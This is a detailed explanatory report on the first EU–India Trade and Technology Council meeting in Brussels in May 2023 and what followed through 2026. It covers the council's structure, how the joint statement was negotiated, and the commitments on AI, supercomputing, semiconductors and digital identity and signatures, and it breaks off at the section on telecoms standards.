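# The first ministerial meeting of the EU–India Trade and Technology Council, Brussels, 16 May 2023

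## Why the council was created and how its first meeting was prepared

On 16 May 2023, three Indian ministers and leading members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, met in Brussels for the first ministerial meeting of the EU–India Trade and Technology Council (TTC). The TTC is a forum in which the two sides coordinate policy on trade, technology and security. It does not pass laws or negotiate treaties. The two sides issued a joint political statement, without legal force, that covered computing, semiconductors, digital public services, telecoms standards, clean technology and trade, and included one short passage on artificial intelligence.

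Two executive vice-presidents of the Commission, Margrethe Vestager (digital policy) and Valdis Dombrovskis (trade), chaired the meeting for the EU. Their Indian co-chairs were Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, the external affairs minister; Piyush Goyal, the commerce and industry minister; and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and information technology. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, also took part, according to *EU wants closer ties with New Delhi on strategic technologies*, a report in the Brussels news bulletin Agence Europe.

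Brussels had expected Ashwini Vaishnaw, the full minister for electronics, to co-chair the meeting rather than Chandrasekhar. The Commission named Vaishnaw when it launched the forum in February, as did PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU-India Trade and Technology Council*, an advance notice of the meeting. But CECE's *New EU-India Trade and Technology Council*, a trade association's note on the launch, already named Chandrasekhar. He was also lower in rank, since a minister of state in India is a junior minister. Vaishnaw co-chaired the second meeting, in 2025, but another minister of state, Jitin Prasada, co-chaired the third, in 2026.

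### Where the idea came from

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, agreed in New Delhi on 25 April 2022 to create the TTC. In their joint press release, which India Education Diary's *EU-India* reproduces, they tasked it with tackling challenges "at the nexus of trade, trusted technology and security". During the visit, von der Leyen called India a technological "powerhouse" and spoke of untapped potential in trade, Agence Europe reported. The two sides formally set up the TTC on 6 February 2023, more than nine months after the agreement.

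The council was modelled on the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) that the EU and the United States had launched in June 2021. Agence Europe's *EU launches Trade and Technology Council (TTC) with New Delhi* described the Indian one as a replica, because in both cases the partners wanted close cooperation and had no trade agreement to build it on. Unlike the United States, however, India was negotiating a trade agreement with the EU at the time. The TTC was India's first forum of this kind with any partner. The EU had meanwhile signed lighter "digital partnerships" with Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, treats the TTC as part of that series.

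The official explanation for the council's creation, "rapid changes in the world's geopolitical environment", is vague. The launch announcement, the European Commission's *EU-India* (2023), is more specific, citing "challenges posed by rival governance models", which mainly means China. Both sides bought a great deal from China and wanted to depend on it less. On the day of the first meeting, Vestager spoke of resilient supply chains for information technology as part of reducing economic risk. The Indian side used similar language three years later, when Jaishankar (2026), in *Press remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar*, complained of over-dependence on limited sources of production and recommended "de-risking" by spreading production more widely.

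India also depended on Russia, which had been its main arms supplier for decades. Von der Leyen's visit came two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when European governments were keen to offer New Delhi other partners. It is harder to tell how far this shaped the TTC. Its founding documents do not mention Russia, and its remit does not include arms. The closest the remit comes to the subject is a line about access to energy. Such a forum could loosen India's ties with Moscow only indirectly, by making Europe a more useful partner in general.

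The commercial case was easier to quantify. Trade in goods between the EU and India reached a record €120 billion in 2022, and trade in digital products and services came to €17 billion, according to the European Commission's *First EU-India Trade and Technology Council focussed on deepening strategic engagement* (2023). The fuller Polish version of that press release, *Pogłębianie strategicznego zaangażowania w handlu i technologii głównym celem pierwszego posiedzenia Rady* (European Commission, 2023), shows that the relationship was lopsided. The EU was India's second-largest trading partner, with 10.8% of its trade, while India was the EU's tenth-largest, with 2% of its trade in goods. Dombrovskis, like von der Leyen a year earlier, talked mostly about potential.

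### How the forum works

The forum's rules are set out in three pages of terms of reference attached to the Council of the EU's *Joint Statement on the establishment of the EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2023). (The Council of the EU represents the member states' governments and is separate from both the Commission and the TTC.) The Commission's executive vice-presidents for digital technology and for trade co-chair the forum with India's ministers for external affairs, commerce and electronics. Each side can bring in colleagues when the agenda calls for it. The EU's foreign policy chief takes part when the subject falls within that office's powers, which is why Borrell attended the first meeting.

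Ministers are to meet at least once a year, alternately in the EU and in India, in person or by video. Between these meetings, three working groups of officials carry out the work, meeting as often as they need to. The terms also allow these groups to take over older EU–India bodies, so that the council does not just add another layer of meetings.

| Working group | Subjects in the terms of reference | Older or planned bodies it could take over |
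|---|---|---|
| Digital and strategic technologies | 5G and 6G, AI, high-performance and quantum computing, semiconductors, cloud systems, cyber security, digital skills, digital platforms, start-ups | Joint task force on AI; joint working group on information and communications technology |
| Clean technologies | Clean energy, waste, plastic in the ocean, the circular economy, cooperation between business incubators and small firms | None |
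| Trade and value chains | Access to critical components, energy and raw materials; trade barriers; investment screening; the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Planned working group on supply chains; senior officials' dialogue on the WTO |

AI is thus one of nine subjects listed for one of the three groups. The lists also don't oblige officials to take up every subject; the first group's work, for example, "may include" those on its list. Some of the mergers did go ahead. The *Brief on India-EU Bilateral Relations*, a July 2026 overview from India's Ministry of External Affairs, confirms that the TTC has absorbed "several other dialogue mechanisms" but doesn't name them.

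The EU and India were also negotiating three agreements outside the TTC, on trade, investment protection and geographical indications (protected product names such as Darjeeling or Champagne). Those talks ran under an existing body, the High-level Trade and Investment Dialogue, and the TTC was only to receive a report on their progress. Because the two processes were separate, a dispute in one need not hold up the other, so a quarrel over tariffs need not delay work on chip research. It also meant that ministers at the TTC had no tariff concessions to offer in exchange for what they wanted there.

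The terms of reference also require "structured and proactive" outreach to business and civil society at every level. Companies, academics and civil society groups had their own events in Brussels on 15 May 2023, the day before the ministers met. Under the terms, a forum on digital investment "will be organized" on the margins of a ministerial meeting, but in the launch announcement ten days later, the Commission wrote only that it "may" be.

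### From first draft to final text

The Commission wrote the joint statement and negotiated it with India, but it could not approve the text alone. To agree a political text with a foreign partner on behalf of the whole EU, the Commission follows a procedure for "non-binding instruments", documents that state intentions without creating legal obligations. It first notifies the member states, then negotiates while keeping their officials informed, and finally asks the Council of the EU to endorse the result.

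Notice of the planned statement went out on 5 April 2023 in the Council of the EU's *Intention to negotiate a non-binding instrument (NBI)* (2023). The Commission's departments for trade, digital policy and research were jointly responsible for it, which roughly matches the three working groups. They wanted the statement to reaffirm both sides' commitment to the TTC, underline the importance of the partnership, and set work plans for the working groups. The last aim was the practical one, since the statement was largely a set of instructions to officials. The member states' ambassadors to the EU then authorised the Commission to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *First EU-India Trade and Technology Council will be held on 15-16 May*.

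The drafts of the joint statement were restricted, but the Austrian parliament's public register of the EU documents it receives shows their dates. The Austrian Parliament's *Draft Joint Statement to be adopted at the meeting* (2023) lists four versions, dated 28 April, 10 May, 12 May and 15 May. The first went to the telecommunications working party of the Council of the EU on 2 May, and ambassadors handled the matter from 10 May.

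Agence Europe's *Semiconductors, 5G and green technologies on agenda* quoted the opening of the 28 April draft: "Rapid changes in the world's geopolitical environment highlight the need for deeper strategic engagement". The Commission had copied the sentence from the terms of reference. Marchal reported in *EU and India to conclude Memorandum of Understanding on semiconductors* that by 10 May the draft described the two partners as "open market economies and pluralistic societies", a phrase missing from the first version. It is not publicly known who asked for the phrase, but it fits the Commission's talk of rival governance models because it describes what the EU and India have in common in terms that exclude China without naming it.

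According to Marchal's report, the ambassadors discussed the text on 10 May and again on Friday 12 May, four days before the meeting, but could not approve it because India had not yet agreed. India was asking for wording on the EU's carbon charge on imports, which the 10 May draft did not mention, and the Commission was willing to negotiate a passage. Other parts were already settled, including the promise of a memorandum of understanding on semiconductors by September 2023, which appeared in both the 10 May draft and the final statement.

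The ambassadors met again on Monday 15 May, the day before the ministers' meeting. Their session began at 3 p.m., according to the Council of the EU's *Coreper II, 15 May 2023* (2023). Agence Europe's *EU is strengthening strategic ties with New Delhi through TTC* reported that they approved Friday's text with two minor changes.

Settling the text this late seems to be normal for this forum. The second meeting was on 28 February 2025, and India introduced substantial amendments on trade only after the Commission had circulated a revised draft on 20 February. The ambassadors examined that draft on 21 February and sent the Commission back to negotiate, and another version followed on 25 February, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2025). In both years the Indian side pressed for changes on trade, even though the main trade negotiations were taking place elsewhere.

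### How to read the joint statement

The 2023 joint statement is not legally binding, and a side that breaks a promise faces only some embarrassment at the next meeting. Some of the statement's promises are firmer than others. Negotiators choose the verbs in such texts carefully, so the verb is usually the best guide to how much the two sides had agreed.

Treaty drafters write "shall" to create a duty, while drafters of non-binding texts prefer "will", which announces an intention. The firmest of the 2023 commitments are those in which the two sides will *undertake* something. For example, Bharat Express' *India, EU to coordinate policies concerning semiconductor sector* reports that the EU and India decided to undertake research projects in quantum and high-performance computing. A few years later, one can check whether those projects exist.

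To *coordinate* is weaker. Each side keeps its own policy and discusses it with the other, so a few meetings between officials would fulfil the promise. To *explore* is weaker still, because two governments can explore an idea, drop it, and still have kept their word. The passage on AI uses both verbs. According to ANI's *India, EU to coordinate within Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the two sides would coordinate within that partnership, to which both already belonged, and explore bilateral cooperation on "trustworthy and responsible" AI.

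The two sides planned only to "coordinate" their semiconductor policies, though "with the aim of" concluding a memorandum by September 2023. The words "the aim of" leave room for delay, but a deadline can matter more than the verb because it gives officials a reason to hurry and outsiders a date on which to ask what has happened. A commitment with neither a date nor a product can stay in progress for years, and it is hard to show that anyone has failed to keep it.

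### The calendar since 2023

The joint statement called for yearly meetings, with the next in India in early 2024, as Chandrashekar Bhat reported in Eastern Eye. That meeting did not take place on schedule. The two sides reviewed the working groups' progress in a virtual stock-taking on 24 November 2023, but ministers did not meet in this format for another fifteen months. Elections probably explain part of the delay. India voted between April and June 2024, the EU voted in June, and a new Commission did not take office until that December.

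The second meeting took place in New Delhi on 28 February 2025, more than 21 months after the first, during a visit by von der Leyen and most of her commissioners. Jaishankar and Goyal were the only co-chairs who had also chaired the first. The EU diplomatic service's *Joint statement on the second meeting* (EEAS, 2025) lists three new European co-chairs, although the terms of reference provide for two: Henna Virkkunen for technology, Maroš Šefčovič for trade and Ekaterina Zaharieva for research. The third meeting followed in Brussels on 15 July 2026, sixteen and a half months later. The meetings have therefore alternated between Europe and India as planned, but both gaps were longer than the planned year. The terms allow ministers to meet by video, but neither side counts the November 2023 stock-taking as a TTC meeting.

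By then the EU and India had decided to give the forum more weight. At their summit in New Delhi on 27 January 2026, their leaders endorsed a joint agenda (republished by the Dutch site 1848 as *Towards 2030*, 2026). Like the 2023 statement, it is not binding, which a closing clause makes explicit. The two sides undertook to strengthen the TTC's "profile and purview", partly by "incorporating a business dimension". A new EU–India Business Forum is to provide industry's views on the working groups' subjects. The TTC's discussions of economic security are to extend to research security and the protection of sensitive technologies. Ministers will also use the TTC to review progress on two of the agenda's main parts, one on prosperity and sustainability and the other on technology and innovation. A separate ministerial dialogue covers defence and foreign policy.

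In July 2026, both sides committed to finalising the planned upgrade by the end of the year, according to the Commission's press release on the third meeting. The same site carries the release as 1848's *EU and India strengthen strategic partnership with third Trade and Technology Council* (2026).

In early December 2026 there was still no announcement that they had done so. Senior officials met in New Delhi on 9 November to review the January agenda. Their joint press release, as reported in IANS's *India and EU review FTA, investment pact, IMEC at Strategic Partnership meeting* (2026), listed the TTC among the subjects discussed but did not mention its upgrade. Modi is expected in Brussels in December, probably to sign the trade agreement on the 16th, according to Prokerala's *India-EU FTA likely to be signed on December 16* (2026). His visit is the one obvious occasion left before the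 deadline.

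## What was agreed on artificial intelligence and advanced computing

The 2023 joint statement covered artificial intelligence in a single sentence. The EU and India promised to coordinate within the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and to "explore bilateral cooperation on trustworthy and responsible Artificial Intelligence", including in research and innovation, as ANI reported. GPAI was an international body that India, the EU and thirteen other founding members set up in 2020 to connect AI research with policy. It produced expert reports but could not make rules, so coordinating there required little of either side.

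The sentence sets no budget, deadline or project, and GPAI is the only organisation it names to do the work. It does not mention the testing of AI systems or the risks of advanced models, although ChatGPT had been available for six months and other governments were already discussing both. Four days after the meeting, G7 leaders launched a process on generative AI at their summit in Hiroshima. Von der Leyen took part and Modi attended as a guest.

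The statement also does not define "trustworthy" or "responsible". In EU usage, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and technically robust. Indian policy papers tended to use the term "responsible AI", so the statement may pair the two words simply to include each side's preferred term. Both words also appear in the 2019 recommendation on AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). GPAI's members treated that recommendation as common ground, and it is the closest thing the EU and India had to a shared definition.

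The Commission's press release, which the documentation centre CDE Almería reproduces, words the AI promise a little more firmly: the partners "committed to seek cooperation" on trustworthy AI. In practice, seeking cooperation is hardly more demanding than exploring it. The press release also omits GPAI and the word "responsible". On supercomputing, it is the weaker of the two texts.

### What each side brought in May 2023

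The EU was still working on its AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses and places strict duties on the makers of high-risk systems. On 11 May 2023, five days before the TTC met, the European Parliament's committees for the internal market and for civil liberties approved a draft of Parliament's position by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The draft added duties for developers of "foundation models", the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

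The committee vote was on Parliament's negotiating position for the AI Act. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, talks with the member states ran until December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Vestager therefore had no finished rules to show the Indian ministers in Brussels in May 2023, or to ask them to match.

India had no AI law, and its electronics ministry had told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering one. A 2018 national strategy treated AI mainly as a tool for development, in fields such as health and farming. The government was preparing a national programme, IndiaAI, but the cabinet did not approve its budget of about $1.25 billion until March 2024.

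The two approaches still differ. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments and conclude that a general AI law is unnecessary for now, according to *Can the EU and India build AI together?* (2026), an analysis from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. The analysis does not treat this difference as an obstacle, because the two sides can share test methods and benchmarks without sharing a law. That is a reasonable view, but the 2023 text included no such work.

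The members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) had elected India as their next chair in November 2022, and India was due to host their summit in December 2023. A promise to coordinate in GPAI gave India European goodwill for its term as chair, and gave the EU a way to work with India on AI without discussing regulation.

The 2023 statement's sentence on AI also does not mention the existing joint task force on AI, which EU and Indian leaders had agreed in May 2021 to get working soon. The longer passage on AI from 2025 does not mention it either. The terms of reference that the Council of the EU circulated in January 2023 allowed the TTC to absorb the task force, so it may be among the unnamed dialogues that the TTC took over.

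### What became of GPAI

According to Anand's *Global Partnership on AI*, a post on a research-data forum, the summit went ahead in New Delhi on 12–14 December 2023 with 29 members, including the EU. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), ministers reiterated their "unwavering commitment" to the OECD's principles and promised to promote "trustworthy, responsible, sustainable and human-centred use of AI". India and the EU both backed the declaration, but so did the other members, so it is poor evidence that the two coordinated with each other in particular.

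In July 2024, at another meeting in New Delhi, GPAI's members merged it with the OECD's work on AI. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name and admitted countries outside the OECD, including India, on equal terms. The EU and India can still coordinate there, but their statement on the second TTC meeting, seven months later, did not mention GPAI.

### Quantum and high-performance computing

The two sides used firmer language about computing, saying they "will undertake" research and development projects in quantum computing and high-performance computing (HPC). In the press release, they would only "cooperate on" such projects. Quantum computing uses the physics of very small particles to tackle some problems that are too hard for ordinary computers, and HPC uses supercomputers for large calculations such as climate modelling. Daily Excelsior's *India, EU committed to deepening partnership*,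 a news agency report, lists subjects the projects "could address": climate change, natural hazards, bioinformatics (the computer analysis of biological data), biomolecular research and drug development.

They could use the stronger verb because officials had settled most of the substance six months earlier. On 21 November 2022 the top official of India's electronics ministry, Alkesh Kumar Sharma, and the head of the Commission's digital department, Roberto Viola, signed an "Intent of Cooperation" by video link. It covered joint work on Indian and European supercomputers in biomolecular medicine, COVID-19 treatments, climate change, natural disasters and quantum computing, according to the European Commission's *India and EU sign Intent for Cooperation agreement in high performance computing* (2022). The May 2023 list omitted COVID-19 but was otherwise much the same.

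India had good reason to want access to European supercomputers. Its National Supercomputing Mission had installed 24 petaflops (24 million billion calculations per second) by late 2022 and expected to add 40 more within a year. LUMI, a single supercomputer in Finland, already had more than ten times the installed capacity. The 2022 document called for Indian researchers to get access to EU supercomputers, but only through European partners and under each machine's normal rules, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research funding.

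The money came from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a Luxembourg body through which the EU and participating countries pool their spending on supercomputers. Its call for proposals to carry out the 2022 document had a deadline of 7 May 2024, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *EuroHPC & India*. EuroHPC JU records that the resulting project, GANANA, began on 1 February 2025 and runs until the end of 2028 with a budget of €4,999,523.

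KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, coordinates GANANA. The ten other European participants include the supercomputing centres of Barcelona, Italy and Finland and the French computer maker Eviden. According to KTH, the Indian partners include the national weather service, a seismology research institute, an immunology research institute and C-DAC, the state computing centre. The partners can use three large European supercomputers (LUMI, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain) and AIRAWAT, an Indian machine built for AI.

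Much of the work involves improving existing scientific software so that it runs faster and on more kinds of machine. According to KTH (2025), its main task is to speed up GROMACS, a program that simulates how molecules move. The partners also exchange staff and are to propose how to fund the collaboration after 2028. They held their launch symposium in Stockholm in May 2025, two years after the first TTC meeting.

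The two sides did what they had promised on HPC, but on a small scale. GANANA has a budget of about €1.3 million a year for eleven European organisations. All the participants listed by EuroHPC JU are European, so the Indian institutions probably fund their own participation. India is one of the large emerging economies that do not automatically qualify for funding from Horizon Europe, the EU research programme behind the call.

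In January 2026 EU and Indian leaders agreed to explore India's association to Horizon Europe, a status that lets a country's researchers apply for funding on nearly the same terms as those in the EU. Formal negotiations began in July, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs. Hindustan Times' *India, EU conclude negotiations over key scientific cooperation programme* (2026) reports that they had ended successfully by 7 November. Association could do more for joint computing research than another project of GANANA's size. But the current programme, worth about €93 billion, ends in 2027, so the benefit will depend largely on whether India also joins its successor.

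The promised cooperation on quantum computing has produced less. The EuroHPC call listed quantum computing among its subjects, but GANANA brings together three European centres that specialise in biomolecular research, the solid earth, and weather and climate. Its objectives, as listed in CORDIS's *Strengthening EU-India collaboration in high-performance computing*, do not include quantum computing. When senior officials reviewed the partnership in November 2026, the two sides still listed quantum technologies among the fields in which they pledged to do more, according to The New Indian Express' *India, EU resolve to boost tech and investment ties* (2026).

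### The AI promise in 2025 and 2026

At the second TTC meeting, in February 2025, ministers devoted a full paragraph to AI. They said it should be "safe, secure, trustworthy, human-centric, sustainable and responsible", six adjectives compared with two in 2023. More usefully, they named the bodies that would do the work. According to the text published by the EEAS, the European AI Office and the India AI Mission agreed to exchange information on "common open research questions for developing trustworthy AI". They also agreed to cooperate more on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and to run joint projects, for example on tools for ethical and responsible AI.

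Neither the AI Office nor the India AI Mission existed in May 2023, which partly excuses the vagueness of the first statement. Their roles differ so much that research questions are one of the few things they can discuss as equals. The AI Office is a department of the Commission that promotes AI in Europe and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The India AI Mission is mainly a funding programme and has no law to enforce. It offers Indian developers subsidised computing and has gathered more than 38,000 of the specialised chips used to train AI models, up from an initial plan for 10,000, according to CEIAS. The Indian company Sarvam AI has used that computing to train an open model with 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The AI Office has no equivalent role for European companies.

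The 2025 paragraph gives no budget or date for the joint projects. They were to "build on the progress made" in the HPC collaboration, but GANANA was then less than four weeks old and its partners had not yet held their launch event. GANANA's stated objectives concern simulation software, shared computing and exchanges between researchers, and do not mention AI, although CEIAS presents the project as an example of research cooperation in AI. AI may well come into the work, since one of the project's machines was built for it.

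The next occasion for cooperation was the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. At their own summit in January, EU and Indian leaders had listed AI among the technologies for the TTC and welcomed the upcoming event, according to the Council of the EU's *EU-India Summit (New Delhi, 27 January 2026)* (2026). CADE's *EU AI Office to host two sessions at India AI Impact Summit* announced that the AI Office planned two panels, one on innovation in the public sector and one on the governance of advanced AI systems. The 2023 sentence had not covered the governance of advanced AI, though a panel creates no commitments. Virkkunen endorsed the summit's declaration for the EU, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). She was also due to attend a round table with industry on AI skills and the movement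 of talent.

In July 2026 the third TTC meeting returned to the language of 2023. The two sides agreed to continue exchanging best practices on AI adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU-India adopted a joint statement following Trade and Technology Council third meeting* (2026). The Tribune gave healthcare as an example of where they would share practice on responsible innovation. They cited the panels at the New Delhi summit as completed work. They agreed only to "explore" a joint roadmap on AI, which could supply the dates and tasks that all three statements lack.

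The AI Office and the India AI Mission do not appear to have published any joint tool, study or project by early December 2026. CEIAS refers to an "India-EU joint initiative on explainable and robust AI", meaning AI whose decisions people can understand and which keeps working in unfamiliar conditions, but gives no partners, budget or results. Officials may be exchanging information privately, which would satisfy that part of the 2025 agreement, but joint tools would be hard to keep private.

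Several EU governments have meanwhile made their own arrangements with India. The German one, as CEIAS describes it, includes exchanging experience of the AI Act, which the TTC's 2025 statement does not mention. A declaration by France and India covers research on large language models as well as norms and standards for AI. Sweden and India have set up a technology and AI "corridor" to connect companies, universities and public agencies. An Indian ministry or company that wants to work with Europeans on AI can therefore use these arrangements without waiting for the TTC's roadmap.

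## What was agreed on semiconductors, digital public infrastructure and connectivity

The September 2023 target for the memorandum of understanding (MoU) on semiconductors was the only deadline in the technology part of the joint statement. The promises on shared digital systems, telecoms standards and skills had no dates.

### Semiconductors

Both sides were already spending heavily on chips. The COVID-19 pandemic had exposed Europe's dependence on imported chips, and the European Commission's question-and-answer document *European Chips Act* (2023) gives this as a reason for the EU's new law. The Chips Act aims to double the EU's share of world production to 20% by 2030, with €43 billion of public and private money. The European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on it in April 2023, four weeks before the TTC met.

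India had a US$10 billion scheme to subsidise chip factories, display factories and plants that assemble, test and package finished chips, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Many of the world's chip designers worked in India, mostly for foreign companies, but the country had no large commercial chip factory.

Agence Europe reported on the day of the meeting that the EU wanted more partners in its chip supply chain. India wanted investment and know-how. Experts cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service saw a larger role for India in packaging, the stage at which a manufacturer encloses a chip and adds its external electrical connections. Packaging was a realistic place to start because a packaging plant costs much less than a chip factory.

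But the two sides were also rivals. A company planning a new plant could ask both for subsidies and take the better offer. Coordinating policy could limit this bidding, but only if each side told the other what it was paying.

On 14 July 2023, the member states' representatives cleared the Commission to negotiate the MoU, according to Agence Europe's *Council gives green light for negotiations with New Delhi* (2023). The two sides then had eleven weeks to meet the end-of-September deadline, which they missed by about eight weeks. Thierry Breton signed for the EU and Ashwini Vaishnaw for India.

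Accounts of the MoU's signing date differ. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves MoU between India and the European Commission on Working Arrangements*, an official Indian notice, gives 21 November 2023. Research Professional News' *EU and India agree on need for joint chips research* (2023) gives 23 November. ERA Portal Austria's *EU and India sign agreement on semiconductors* (2023) gives 24 November, as does an Indian foreign ministry press release reported by NDTV. Breton and Vaishnaw may have signed on different days. The Commission announced the MoU on 24 November, the day ministers held their online stock-taking.

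IEU Monitoring, which reproduces the Commission's announcement, lists four things that the EU and India "intend" to do:

- share experience and information about their chip industries;
- identify research that universities, institutes and companies could do together;
- promote skills, and encourage direct investment;
- ensure a level playing field, partly by telling each other about the public subsidies they grant.

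The exchange of information on subsidies is the most specific of these and deals directly with the rivalry between the two sides. The research clause mentions advanced packaging, chip design and raw materials, but the summaries of the MoU mention no budget or joint project. According to PMIndia, the MoU runs until both sides confirm that they have achieved its objectives or one of them withdraws.

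Fifteen months later, at the second TTC meeting, ministers agreed to "explore" joint research. EEAS's *Joint statement on the second meeting* (2025) lists the topics:

- chip design;
- heterogeneous integration, which combines separately made chips in one package;
- more sustainable chip technologies;
- process design kits, the files that tell designers what a particular factory can make.

The MoU had already included design and packaging, so the list partly restated the old one in more technical terms. Ministers also promised a programme of exchanges and training in chip skills for students and young professionals.

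In January 2026 the two sides' leaders committed to "implement" the MoU and repeated most of the 2025 research topics in their joint agenda, which 1848 republished. At the third TTC meeting in July 2026, the two sides still spoke of developing "a practical cooperation framework" for semiconductors. Virkkunen said that day that the EU and India were moving "from dialogue to practical cooperation", but they had made little progress on chips. The MoU was itself meant to set out how they would cooperate, and almost three years later they were planning another framework.

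India's chip industry has grown since the meeting, but its first big projects had partners from outside the EU. The American company Micron won approval in June 2023 for a packaging plant in Gujarat. In February 2024 the government approved a chip factory that the Indian group Tata planned with Taiwan's PSMC. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Tapping into the momentum* (2025), an assessment of the TTC, argues that the council is hard to separate from each side's wider industrial and trade policies. Chips are a good example, because subsidies strongly influence where companies build, and each government sets its own.

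### Digital public infrastructure

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and companies build their own services. India's systems, known together as the India Stack, have three main parts:

- **Aadhaar** gives residents a 12-digit identity number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. More than 1.3 billion people have one.
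- **The Unified Payments Interface (UPI)** moves money instantly between accounts at different banks, usually by phone.
- **Consent-based data sharing** lets people send their records from one institution to another. A loan applicant, for example, can tell a licensed intermediary to pass bank records to a lender. The intermediary cannot read them.

The EU has no single equivalent of the India Stack. Its closest match for the identity part is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for official documents such as identity cards, driving licences and diplomas. Users choose what to reveal, so they can prove that they are over 18 without giving their name. In May 2023 the wallet was still a legislative proposal, so the ministers were promising to connect systems that hundreds of millions of Indians used every day with one that Europe had yet to build. The law took effect a year later and gave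 member states until the end of 2026 to offer a wallet.

In the 2023 joint statement, the EU and India agreed to work on making their systems more interoperable, ANI reported. On that basis, they would jointly promote "secure, privacy-preserving solutions" to benefit developing countries.

India had a particular reason to want this passage, because it held the 2023 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and was using it to promote DPI abroad. DPI was one of three main subjects the G20's digital ministers discussed in Bangalore that August, according to European Office of Cyprus' *G20*. European support in May helped India present its approach as more than a national export. In the European Commission's press release, Vestager spoke of using DPI to give citizens better services. The EU also had a strategic interest in offering developing countries an alternative to Chinese technology,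 although the passage does not mention it.

The safeguards in the 2023 passage applied only to the solutions for developing countries, but in the 2025 statement the two sides agreed to connect systems "that respect human rights" and protect personal data, privacy and intellectual property. This matters most for Aadhaar, which uses biometric data, one of the kinds of data that EU law protects most strictly. The 2025 wording could set a condition that systems must meet before they are connected, or it could simply describe the systems both sides already have.

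The same paragraph replaced "developing countries" with "third countries" and dropped the words "secure, privacy-preserving" from the promise to promote DPI abroad. Neither statement names a country, a system or a budget for that work, so it is hard to say what would count as keeping the promise.

### What interoperability requires: the example of a signature

A company in Pune might electronically sign a supply contract and email it to a buyer in Lyon. The signing software calculates a short code from the contract's text and locks it with a secret key that only the signer controls. The buyer's software recalculates the code and uses a matching public key to compare it with the original. If the codes match, nobody has changed the contract since the company signed it. This already works across borders because India and Europe use much the same mathematics.

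The buyer also needs to know who holds the secret key. A certifying authority checks the signer's identity and issues a certificate linking the key to a name. In India a government office, the Controller of Certifying Authorities, licenses the companies and agencies that do this. EU member states approve their own providers and publish lists of them, which European software checks. If the Indian authority is not on any list, the software will warn the buyer that it cannot confirm who signed, even though the signature is technically valid.

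EU law is also an obstacle. Courts cannot reject a signature merely because it is electronic, but only a "qualified" signature automatically has the same force as a handwritten one. The signer of a qualified signature must use an approved provider and a secure device. An Indian signature can gain that status only if the EU formally recognises the Indian providers. Until then, the buyer in Lyon may have to prove in a dispute that the signature is genuine.

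In 2025 ministers emphasised the need for mutual recognition of electronic signatures, which the 2023 statement had not singled out. On 27 January 2026, the day of the EU–India summit, the top official of India's electronics ministry and the head of the Commission's digital department signed an arrangement on "advanced" electronic signatures and seals (a seal is an organisation's equivalent of a personal signature). SMEStreet's *MeitY DG CONNECT Agreement For Cross Border E Signatures* lists contracts, invoices and compliance documents among the arrangement's uses.

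According to Construction World's *MeitY And DG CONNECT Sign Arrangement On Electronic Signatures*, the arrangement will speed up the validation of documents and provide "clearer pathways for mutual recognition of service providers". It should help the buyer in Lyon find out who signed the contract. It probably does not solve the legal problem, because a pathway is only a step towards recognition, and advanced signatures rank below qualified ones in EU law. It is still the most practical result of the DPI promise so far, and the Controller of Certifying Authorities is responsible for implementing it in India.

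The EU and India also concluded their trade negotiations on 27 January. The agreement's digital chapter covers the interoperability of digital identity systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union and India concluded negotiations for a Free Trade Agreement*. The agreement will be legally binding once it enters into force, unlike anything agreed in the TTC, but clauses of this kind often only require governments to make an effort.

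### Linking the identity systems

By early 2026, Europe and India were testing whether Aadhaar and the EU wallet could work together, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India, EU Test Digital Identity Interoperability as Twin Transition Gains Shape*. Almost three years after the first TTC meeting, panellists at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi said that compatible identity systems could become the first tangible product of EU–India cooperation.

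At the third meeting, in July 2026, the two sides proposed a pilot project linking the EU wallet with DigiLocker, an Indian government service that stores official documents. The Tribune's *India-EU Trade and Technology Council advances cooperation across 3 key working groups* also reports that they took up electronic signatures again. DigiLocker is a better match for the wallet than Aadhaar because DigiLocker and the wallet both let people present documents issued by someone else, while Aadhaar relies on a central database to confirm people's identities. An Indian graduate could, for instance, send a degree certificate straight from DigiLocker to a German university, which could check that it was authentic before deciding whether to accept the degree.

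Companies also want a clear legal framework for sharing digital identity data between the EU and India, according to *EU TTC Business Forum Key Takeaways* (2026), a list of requests from business. Tests can show that two systems can exchange data, but a bank or employer also needs to know whether it may use the data and who is liable for mistakes.

Work on payments has moved faster, mostly outside the TTC. In July 2023 the international arm of India's payments operator agreed with the French company Lyra to bring UPI to France, starting with the Eiffel Tower that September, according to BW Businessworld's *India, France commit to further deepening cooperation in digital public infrastructure*. The service opened there in February 2024. It lets Indian visitors pay from their Indian accounts but does not connect European banks to UPI. In November 2025 India's central bank announced that it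 and the European Central Bank would start work on such a connection by linking UPI to the euro area's instant payment system.

### Telecoms standards and connectivity

In the 2023 statement, the two sides promised to cooperate more closely on standards for information technology and telecoms, "with a particular focus on promoting interoperable standards". The Commission's press release, reproduced by CDE Almería, specifies 5G, telecoms and the Internet of Things (devices that exchange data over a network).

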